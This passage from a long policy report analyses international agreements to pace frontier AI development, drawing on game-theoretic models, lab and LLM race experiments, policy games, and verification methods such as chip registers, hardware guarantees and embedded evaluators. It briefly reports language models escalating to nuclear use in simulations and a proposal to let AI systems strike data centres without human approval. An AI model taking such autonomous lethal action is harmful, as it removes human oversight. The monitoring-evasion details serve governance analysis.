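| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

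If monitoring costs half as much, the planned pause length of 36 months sets the limit. A state that started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the pause ended.

Matching safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulations, it cuts the risk under a three-year mutual pause by about a third. If the 10 percent risk behind C falls by the same proportion, C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries can accept more monitoring. This benefit would disappear if the verified safety program raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

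Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by catching up with a paused leader, which is open to doubt. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower overtakes the leader but then moves slowly because it has nobody to copy. The leader still completes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's program.

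### Closely matched rivals

The follower in the main example depends on copying. A follower with more compute of its own is more dangerous, even if it is also six months behind. If copying supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress instead of 81 percent, cooperation holds only until month 8. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement fails from the start unless monitoring gets cheaper.

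If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to count as decisive. Suppose it is as much progress as a country at full speed makes in the first 12 months of the takeoff period. Then d months into the pause, a cheat could make that much progress in

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. Cooperation holds until month 12.4. If a decisive lead takes only six months of progress, cooperation never starts.

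Unequal expected shares of control can shorten or lengthen an agreement, depending on which country they favour. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control instead of half, both after a race and under the agreement, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. If the leader expects only 45 percent, the follower is less tempted to cheat, and cooperation lasts until month 25.7.

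Plan A would make the two countries more alike, because companies would have to publish their research and, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes, China would nearly catch up in compute. Four years into Plan A's five-year pause, Gan's formula for equal countries gives a window of about one month. Monitoring would then have to cost no more than 15 percent of what Gan assumes.

Plan A's partial answer is to slow the growth of compute. According to Forethought, Plan A expects compute to grow by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (26 to 100 percent) a year from 2034, compared with 300 percent a year in Gan's model. In the middle of that range, the same method gives a window of 6.5 months after four years, and cooperation lasts until about month 44.

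But that calculation starts the pause with a full window, and by 2035 the world would have far more compute than when the deal began. Forethought estimates that compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With a two-week window, monitoring would have to cost about a fourteenth of Gan's figure.

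Monitoring might be as cheap as Gan assumed, though Gan chose that cost for illustration. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for Plan A's inspections would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. But with a window of days, money may matter less than whether inspectors could work fast enough and whether a government would act on their findings at once.

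### When nobody believes the threat to restart

Deterrence fails if a country that discovers a breakout would rather wait than restart. With the standard numbers, waiting gives it a payoff of 0.6 and restarting gives it 1.0, so it restarts. A more dangerous race would lower R. With the other numbers fixed, restarting is better only if a race carries less than a 53 percent risk of catastrophe.

The standard numbers represent the risks as governments might see them. In Gan's own scenario, the risk from a race starts at 80 percent, so at first no amount of inspection can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat of one becomes believable after about six months. At the standard cost of monitoring, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

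In the low-risk version of the scenario, full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk and a race between the two countries carries 28 percent. The threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little that cooperation lasts only a few days. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts about five months.

So the agreement works best when governments think a race would be bad, but not so bad that they would never start one. A government that fully accepted the AI Futures Project's estimate of the danger would be keen to sign the agreement but would struggle to enforce it, unless it had some way to respond to a breakout other than racing.

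### A simpler test of stability

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a simpler model. They consider chips with a built-in processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1, and the value of either losing a race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

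value of winning × chance of no catastrophe × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a country should keep the agreement unless cheating gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that chips that report quickly would keep this chance closer to 50 percent, because the other side could respond before the cheater gained much of a lead.

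If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74 to 56 percent. The limit also depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3, the limit is 68 percent.

The model has no clock, but it is easy to see how one would work. As compute accumulates, a cheat can do more before anyone responds, so its chance of winning rises. If winning were almost certain, only the risk of catastrophe would deter it, and that risk would have to exceed 33 percent. (The paper prints a formula that would put this threshold at 67 percent, but its own inequality gives 33.)

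Chips could also enforce the rules themselves, for instance by blocking the training of models above a certain size. Aarne and Petrie suspect that this would be less stable than using chips that only report, because a country that found a way around the restrictions could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. With reporting alone, the rival could respond immediately. The drawback of reporting alone is that both countries would have large amounts of unrestricted compute ready to use, so any breakdown of the agreement would be very fast.

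### What inspection gives away

In Gan's model, monitoring has only a financial cost, but real inspections can also reveal things that a country wants to hide. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

Their point can be added to Gan's second test. Suppose inspection exposes secrets worth 0.3 to each country, whether or not anyone cheats. The most either will pay for monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the shortest workable window lengthens to 8.6 months, and cooperation ends around month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the secrets are worth more than 0.64, there is no agreement.

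The secrets at stake include how companies train their models and how their customers, including armed forces, use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its proposal but accepts them as better than a race. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes reducing such leaks with a device that would let a separate facility check a data centre's work while making it infeasible to smuggle the results out.

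Plan A would instead make companies publish how they train their models, though conversations with customers would stay private. Inspectors would then have much less to steal. The AI Futures Project considers publication more attractive for the United States as part of an international deal than as a unilateral step, partly because China would have to publish too.

However, publication gives away the American lead in methods, and in Gan's model that lead lengthens the response window. Publication also helps any secret project. The plan is meant to limit that help by getting most progress from larger amounts of compute, which a hidden project can't copy. A comment under *additional research for plan a* quotes the plan's estimate that China could secretly hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute when the deal begins.

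### Deterrence by sabotage

In Gan's game, a country that inspectors catch cheating ends up in the same race it would have faced without an agreement. A harsher response would deter more cheating. If getting caught left a country with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the required chance of detection would fall from 32 to 22 percent, and cooperation would last until about month 31.

Plan A includes a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. A country that detected a breach would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Kokotajlo argues that the compute built during the deal should not remain after it ends,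 because it would make a later race much faster.

Forethought doubts that a country would carry out a threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. China would lose an enormous amount of wealth and might also fall further behind. Both countries would still have some older chips in storage, but on Forethought's figures, China would then have a tenth of America's compute, down from about half. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

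The threat to destroy compute has a similar problem to the threat to restart, but under the opposite conditions. A government is more willing to destroy compute the more it fears a race, and less willing if it thinks it could win one. Plan A's threat therefore depends on successive leaders in both countries staying afraid of superintelligence. Forethought suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems that would bomb a cheating country's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm much worse.

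Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that data centres that are easy to destroy may tempt a rival to strike first or seize them. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relies on weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Another critique, *AI 2040*, argues that Plan A includes detail on how each country could watch and destroy the other's compute, but almost nothing on how the two would make decisions together.

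Dan Hendrycks and co-authors had earlier proposed a form of deterrence that needs no agreement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project by covertly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. They argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that the leading powers are already in this position.

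Sabotage could fill the gap in Gan's high-risk case, because a country could stop a breakout without starting a race. It would still have to find the project in time and accept the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. For example, a state might learn to protect or hide its data centres, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack early.

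Forethought's alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly, which would remove the need for such threats. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only as compute grows, so a freeze would stop it from shrinking. Better software can leak to secret projects, though, and AI that improves through more compute is probably easier to keep safe than AI that improves through new methods. Forethought leans towards starting with the freeze because it is easier to reverse than a huge build-up. Governments could build more data centres later, but they would struggle to persuade anyone to tear existing ones down.

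## Experiments with people, simulations and policy games

The formal models describe how rational parties would act under an agreement. Real people may trust each other more or less than the parties in these models do. Experiments can measure the difference, though the participants are usually students or online volunteers playing for small sums.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, every company knows exactly where safety ends. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much cooperation depends on this kind of knowledge. They had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game about climate change in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. The chips stood for cuts in emissions, and each one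 paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students made non-binding pledges of how many chips they would buy, which everyone could see.

In one version, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range around 150, with every number in it equally likely.

The width of the range determines which game the students are playing. A €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 that comes back. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If it is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. The game is therefore a stag hunt if the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider. Even then, the group is much better off cooperating. With a range of 140 to 160, each student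 ends up €16 better off if everyone buys 16 chips than if nobody buys any.

| Chips needed | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total, otherwise nothing | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
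| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping catastrophe. In the last three rows, catastrophe was certain for every group but one, which lowered its chance by 7 percent. The theory predicted almost exactly where cooperation would collapse, but it wrongly predicted that nobody would buy any chips beyond that point. Many students still bought the ten cheap chips, though with the widest range only two of the hundred bought all twenty. If companies behave similarly, they might keep the inexpensive parts of a pacing agreement and drop the slowdown.

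An earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation. That makes sense if people respond to the average loss, which can stay the same even when the exact loss is uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments of this kind and reports that groups cooperate more when the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

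This is discouraging for AI because developers are nowhere near agreeing on where the danger starts. The experiments fit Gan's prediction of a race when danger rises gradually, which resembles a very wide range of possible thresholds. They also fit Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing is possible at a known threshold. Better safety testing could narrow the range, but a modest improvement may accomplish nothing. In the experiments, narrowing it from 100 chips to 30 still left every group facing certain catastrophe.

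The students chose only once and couldn't respond to each other's purchases, which made their task harder than the one AI companies face. But it was easier in that they all accepted the same odds, whereas AI companies disagree about the odds. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, an agreement needs penalties, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

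### Pledges and common commitments

The students' pledges mattered only when keeping them was in the students' interest, as the one-shot models predict. But *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* lists many other experiments in which promises and verbal agreements raised cooperation in social dilemmas, in some cases by more than punishment or threats did. It is unclear whether people feel bound by a promise or only use it to signal what they already meant to do. An executive who promised restraint might also feel bound, but would answer to a board and might leave before having to keep the promise.

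Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels (2021) found in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* that groups cooperated more when they negotiated a single commitment that applied equally to everyone than when each member negotiated its own. This was true even though cooperation cost some members more than others, and whether or not the experimenters enforced the result. Enforcement increased cooperation more when the commitment was common than when commitments were individual.

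This supports the idea behind matching rules, that people will offer more if the same offer binds everyone else. But nobody in a game of this kind wins a prize by getting ahead, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a common commitment would hold under the temptation that AI companies face.

### Repeated games and imperfect monitoring

Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma come closer to the situation of rivals who watch each other. Experimenters make a game "infinitely" repeated by ending it at random, so players never know which round is the last. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments. People cooperated more when cooperation could, in theory, be an equilibrium. When it couldn't, cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience, which the same researchers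 had also found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

Many people still defect even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation becomes common only when it is a good choice even for someone who is quite unsure what the other player will do. The minimum weight of 0.32 on the next round, from Gan's payoffs, assumes that the rival follows the grim trigger. If a party thinks its rival is as likely to race from the start as to follow the grim trigger, the minimum rises to 0.42. Between 0.32 and 0.42, an agreement could fail even though cooperation is an equilibrium, because neither side trusts the other enough to begin.

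Inspectors of a pacing agreement will sometimes make mistakes, but laboratory results on imperfect monitoring are more encouraging. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had people play the same repeated dilemma while seeing either each other's exact past actions, a noisy signal that both players shared, or a noisy signal that each player saw alone. Players sustained cooperation in all three versions. When the signals were noisy, they used more complicated strategies and were more lenient, which limited the damage from false alarms.

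People seem to work out without instruction that a grim trigger would do badly there. However, a player who forgave a real betrayal in this experiment lost a little money and could retaliate later, whereas a government that dismissed evidence of a breakout as noise might not get another chance. These results therefore apply better to minor violations than to a secret rush to build superintelligence.

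### Simulated races in which developers imitate success

Evolutionary game theory assumes that players calculate much less. Developers in a population follow fixed strategies, and occasionally one copies another that is doing better. The Anh Han and colleagues applied this to AI in *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, some developers always take safety precautions, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

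In each round, two developers split a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. Safe development costs *c* and has a speed of 1, while unsafe development costs nothing and has a speed *s* above 1. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes 60 percent of the benefit, or 2.4. The safe one gets the remaining 1.6, or 0.6 after its cost of 1. Two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 2 each. Unsafe play therefore always yields more in the short run, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything, including a large final prize.

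If that prize is much larger than the other payoffs, we can easily calculate when unsafe play spreads. Let p be the chance of disaster, and count the prize per round of work. Two safe developers each expect half of it. Unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast but keep the prize with probability 1 − p, so a population of them does worse than a safe population if s(1 − p) is below 1. At s = 1.5, this happens when the disaster risk is above 33 percent. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize unless there is a disaster. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, unsafe play therefore earns more until the risk passes 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, imitation spreads unsafe play even though everyone would be better off if all developers played safe.

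When the risk is below 33 percent, speed is the better choice in the model, and a regulator that punished all unsafe developers would hold back useful innovation. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), they propose an alternative in which two developers can agree to act safely and accept a penalty if they break the agreement. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this leads to high levels of whichever behaviour is best for the population, at every level of risk. Only developers who break an agreement are penalised, so developers can still go fast where speed does little harm.

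The penalty for breaking a commitment must still be large enough. In a related simulation, *Commitment & cooperation in social dilemmas with diverse individual preferences* uses a theoretical condition for when commitments should spread. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.6 to each party, joining must cost less than 0.24. If joining costs 0.1, the penalty must exceed about 0.2. An agreement with expensive inspections and a mild penalty would not meet this condition.

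These simulations show that voluntary commitments can spread without a central authority deciding who must join, provided someone can catch and punish violators. They are a poor guide to how a handful of frontier companies would adopt such commitments. In the simulations, commitments spread through imitation, which takes many races, and no company would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone. The model also leaves out the shared hazard behind most arguments for pacing, because a disaster ruins only the careless developer.

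### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this model into a game for people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished. Each played one of two companies, taking 1 step per round by developing safely or 1.5 by developing unsafely. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had developed unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

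The next table gives each player's expected payoff in a nine-round race. The predictions come from the evolutionary model at its main setting.

| Maximum setback risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Predicted unsafe choices | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

People played more safely than the model predicted at low and medium risk, and far more recklessly at high risk. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no difference, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict how they played.

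Part of the explanation may be that a player could win with little risk. Against a rival that stayed safe for nine rounds, one unsafe move was enough to win. Even in the version that punished constant recklessness most harshly, that move carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raised the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han's model fits the results better only when they add a lot of noise. At the main setting, a player almost always copies a strategy that earns 10 units more than its own. At the best-fitting setting, it does so 52 percent of the time, barely above chance.

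The rival's last move predicted behaviour best. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had played unsafe. This fits the assumption in the repeated-game models that people answer restraint with restraint. But some pairs are more reckless throughout, which weakens this evidence. In a second analysis that allows for this, the effect is less than half as large as the comparable estimate in the first, and just short of statistical significance. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still, because only some versions of the analysis linked falling behind to unsafe play after both players had been safe.

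Players could not promise restraint, inspect each other or agree on a penalty in any version of the experiment, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. So the experiment tests how people behave in a race, but does not show whether an agreement would have slowed them down. The researchers list commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the things to test next.

### Language models as players

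In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, but used a different mix of strategies.

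Some of the models played mechanically, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe on nearly every move when the maximum risk was low and on almost none when it was high. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, but Opus 5 followed only two.

Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the instructions described a company's executive as the most risk-seeking type instead of the most cautious. The researchers also tested comprehension of the game in one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but the researchers did not test them this way.

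Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16, 27 and 22 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 84, 87 and 84 percent. These results don't show the steady rise with more competitors that Gan's model predicts, but they aren't a clean test of that prediction because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

Results from other games vary just as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they had become more alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three frontier models played 21 matches of simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, according to Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*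 (2026). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of eight nations in which every model tended towards arms racing. But in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), the AI players avoided escalation in two versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis and compared them with language models. The two groups broadly agreed at a high level but differed significantly in particular actions and strategies. Language models can't show whether states would keep a pacing agreement, since the result could depend on which model plays and how the prompt describes its role. Such simulations are more useful for cheaply finding flaws in a proposed agreement before testing it on people.

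### Policy games

Policy games use fewer players than laboratory experiments but simulate a much more detailed world. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the future of AI, typically four teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, who include the game's developers, studied 43 sessions held over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements but then often had trouble making them last.

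Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a race usually developed between the companies, which emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Katzke and Futerman warn about this danger, which most of the formal models leave out because they give each party only two choices, restraint or racing.

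These games show which moves people think of in a crisis, but not how likely those moves are. The designers decide what the technology can do and how well an attack works, and players face no real losses if they choose badly. The organisers also don't run the same scenario with and without a pacing agreement, so they can't measure its effect.

RAND, an American research organisation, runs narrower exercises in which participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to cut short its usual procedures. In terms of the two-by-two game, they put a higher value on advancing alone (T).

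Participants also disagreed about how much time the government had, because they defined AGI differently. Parties to a pacing agreement that took effect at "AGI" would face the same problem as Barrett and Dannenberg's students, and each side could also choose the definition that suited it.

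## Technical means of checking compliance

A pacing agreement needs limits on things inspectors can observe, because they can't check compliance with a term as vague as "AGI". They can observe the number and location of each party's AI chips, the size and purpose of its training runs, the research its AI systems do, and the unreleased models it uses internally.

The list runs roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive and specialised, come from a few factories, and are needed by the thousands to train a frontier model. Research done by AI agents is harder to detect because an agent testing a new training method looks from outside much like one answering a customer.

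### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would list the existing chips from owners' declarations, confirm the list by visiting data centres, and add each new chip as it left the factory. If a chip later went missing, they would know something was wrong even if they did not yet know where it was.

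This needs no new technology. If a government let them in, inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras at once.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip signals and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key to identify itself, but anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method.

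### Finding out what the chips are doing

A data centre could keep a log of every job its chips run. Inspectors would confirm enough of the log to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. To confirm a training job, they could take a saved copy of the partly trained model, rerun the next few declared training steps, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

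Rerunning a computing job to check it requires the company's code and data, which neither side would hand to the other. The rerun would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that rivals could easily agree on one.

Power use gives some indication of what chips are doing, but a determined state could probably disguise training as ordinary use of models by customers. Temporary access to the code running on the chips would help, because inspectors could then learn how power use varies with each kind of job.

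Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In training, chips constantly exchange large updates, while a model that answers questions only has to send out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with everything else. The group could still serve customers but would be nearly useless in a training run spread over thousands of chips. Limiting connections this way requires only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to see any code.

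### Chips that enforce limits

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a second, secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the job its owner declared, or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

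Each country would have to trust that the other had not built a secret weakness into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of secretly weakening two American encryption standards. They suggest an open design that both sides review line by line, or two processors in every device, one from each bloc. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent.

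Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one device in every thousand. If someone has tampered with *n* devices, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and over 99 percent for 5,000, but only about 10 percent for 100. Sampling therefore suits a pacing agreement fairly well, because a secret training run needs thousands of chips. It is much weaker against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model. (All of this assumes that the testers recognise tampering when they see it.)

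### People and intelligence agencies

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that leave no trace on a chip, such as a research programme that a company has renamed. Scher and Thiergart expect both methods to work well and note that both have long been used in other fields. They probably work better in open societies, because a government that plans to cheat can frighten its researchers into silence.

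Intelligence agencies are the main defence against undeclared sites. Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for violations and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear technology. But an agency may be unwilling to explain how it knows about a violation, which makes the accusation easier to deny.

| Method | Main cost | What it exposes | Effect on a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Cooperation of chipmakers and owners | Who has how many chips | Less hidden compute, so a slower breakout |
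| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors with regular access | Equipment and layout | Higher chance of discovery |
| Location signals | Better-protected chips | Rough location | Faster discovery of moved chips |
| Power monitoring | Meters | When a site is busy | Slightly higher chance of discovery |
| Limits on connections | Less flexible data centres | Very little | Makes large training runs impractical |
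| Re-running training jobs | A data centre both sides trust | Code and data, if it leaks | Higher chance of discovery, after the fact |
| Guarantee processors | Extra hardware on every chip | Little, if the design is sound | Faster discovery, or prevention |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Legal protection for staff | Whatever staff know | Higher chance of discovery |
| National intelligence | Agencies' time | Whatever the agencies find | Higher chance of finding undeclared sites |

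A method can help without catching anyone, since a cheat with fewer hidden chips takes longer to catch up.

The cost estimates for Plan A's inspections are low, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting a state to accept foreign inspectors, or partly foreign hardware, in its most valuable data centres.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, combined most of these methods in a draft treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations a training run can use.

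Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively, so training either one again would be illegal.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could assemble more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, they would reach the threshold for monitored training in a week but would need about two years to reach the threshold for banned training. The limits on chips and training are therefore reasonably consistent.

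A ban set as low as 10^24 operations is very demanding to enforce inside monitored sites. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips. The remaining 1 percent equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could pass 10^24 operations in 12 days. An isolated group of 128 chips would take three months. If the ban were set at 10^27 instead, the 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach it.

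The draft sets a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. A pacing agreement that restrained only the largest runs would be much easier to check, at least until better methods made smaller runs just as powerful.

To stop that from happening, the draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved runs used only methods from an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The proposal presents this as manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

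Existing chips could keep serving customers under the agreement, so a country that openly left could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more. The proposal avoids this to preserve the uses of today's AI, and relies on governments to detect and respond to a breach. Its enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions and extend to disrupting a project by other means.

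### Evaluators inside companies

Companies can give outside evaluators access without waiting for a treaty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give a team of them ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei considered these evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

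Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a practical reason for evaluators to work inside AI companies. External evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Such tests could also miss violations of an agreement that limits internal use of new models, since a company could break it without releasing anything.

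The outside evaluator METR has quickly gained more access to Anthropic. For a review in October 2025, METR worked from internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. A year later, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

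The independent evaluators working at Anthropic can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share architectural details when a question requires them. Withholding the architecture is awkward for a pacing agreement, since a better architecture can make a model more capable with no extra chips. Evaluators would still see the model's test results, but might not know what had caused an improvement.

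Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

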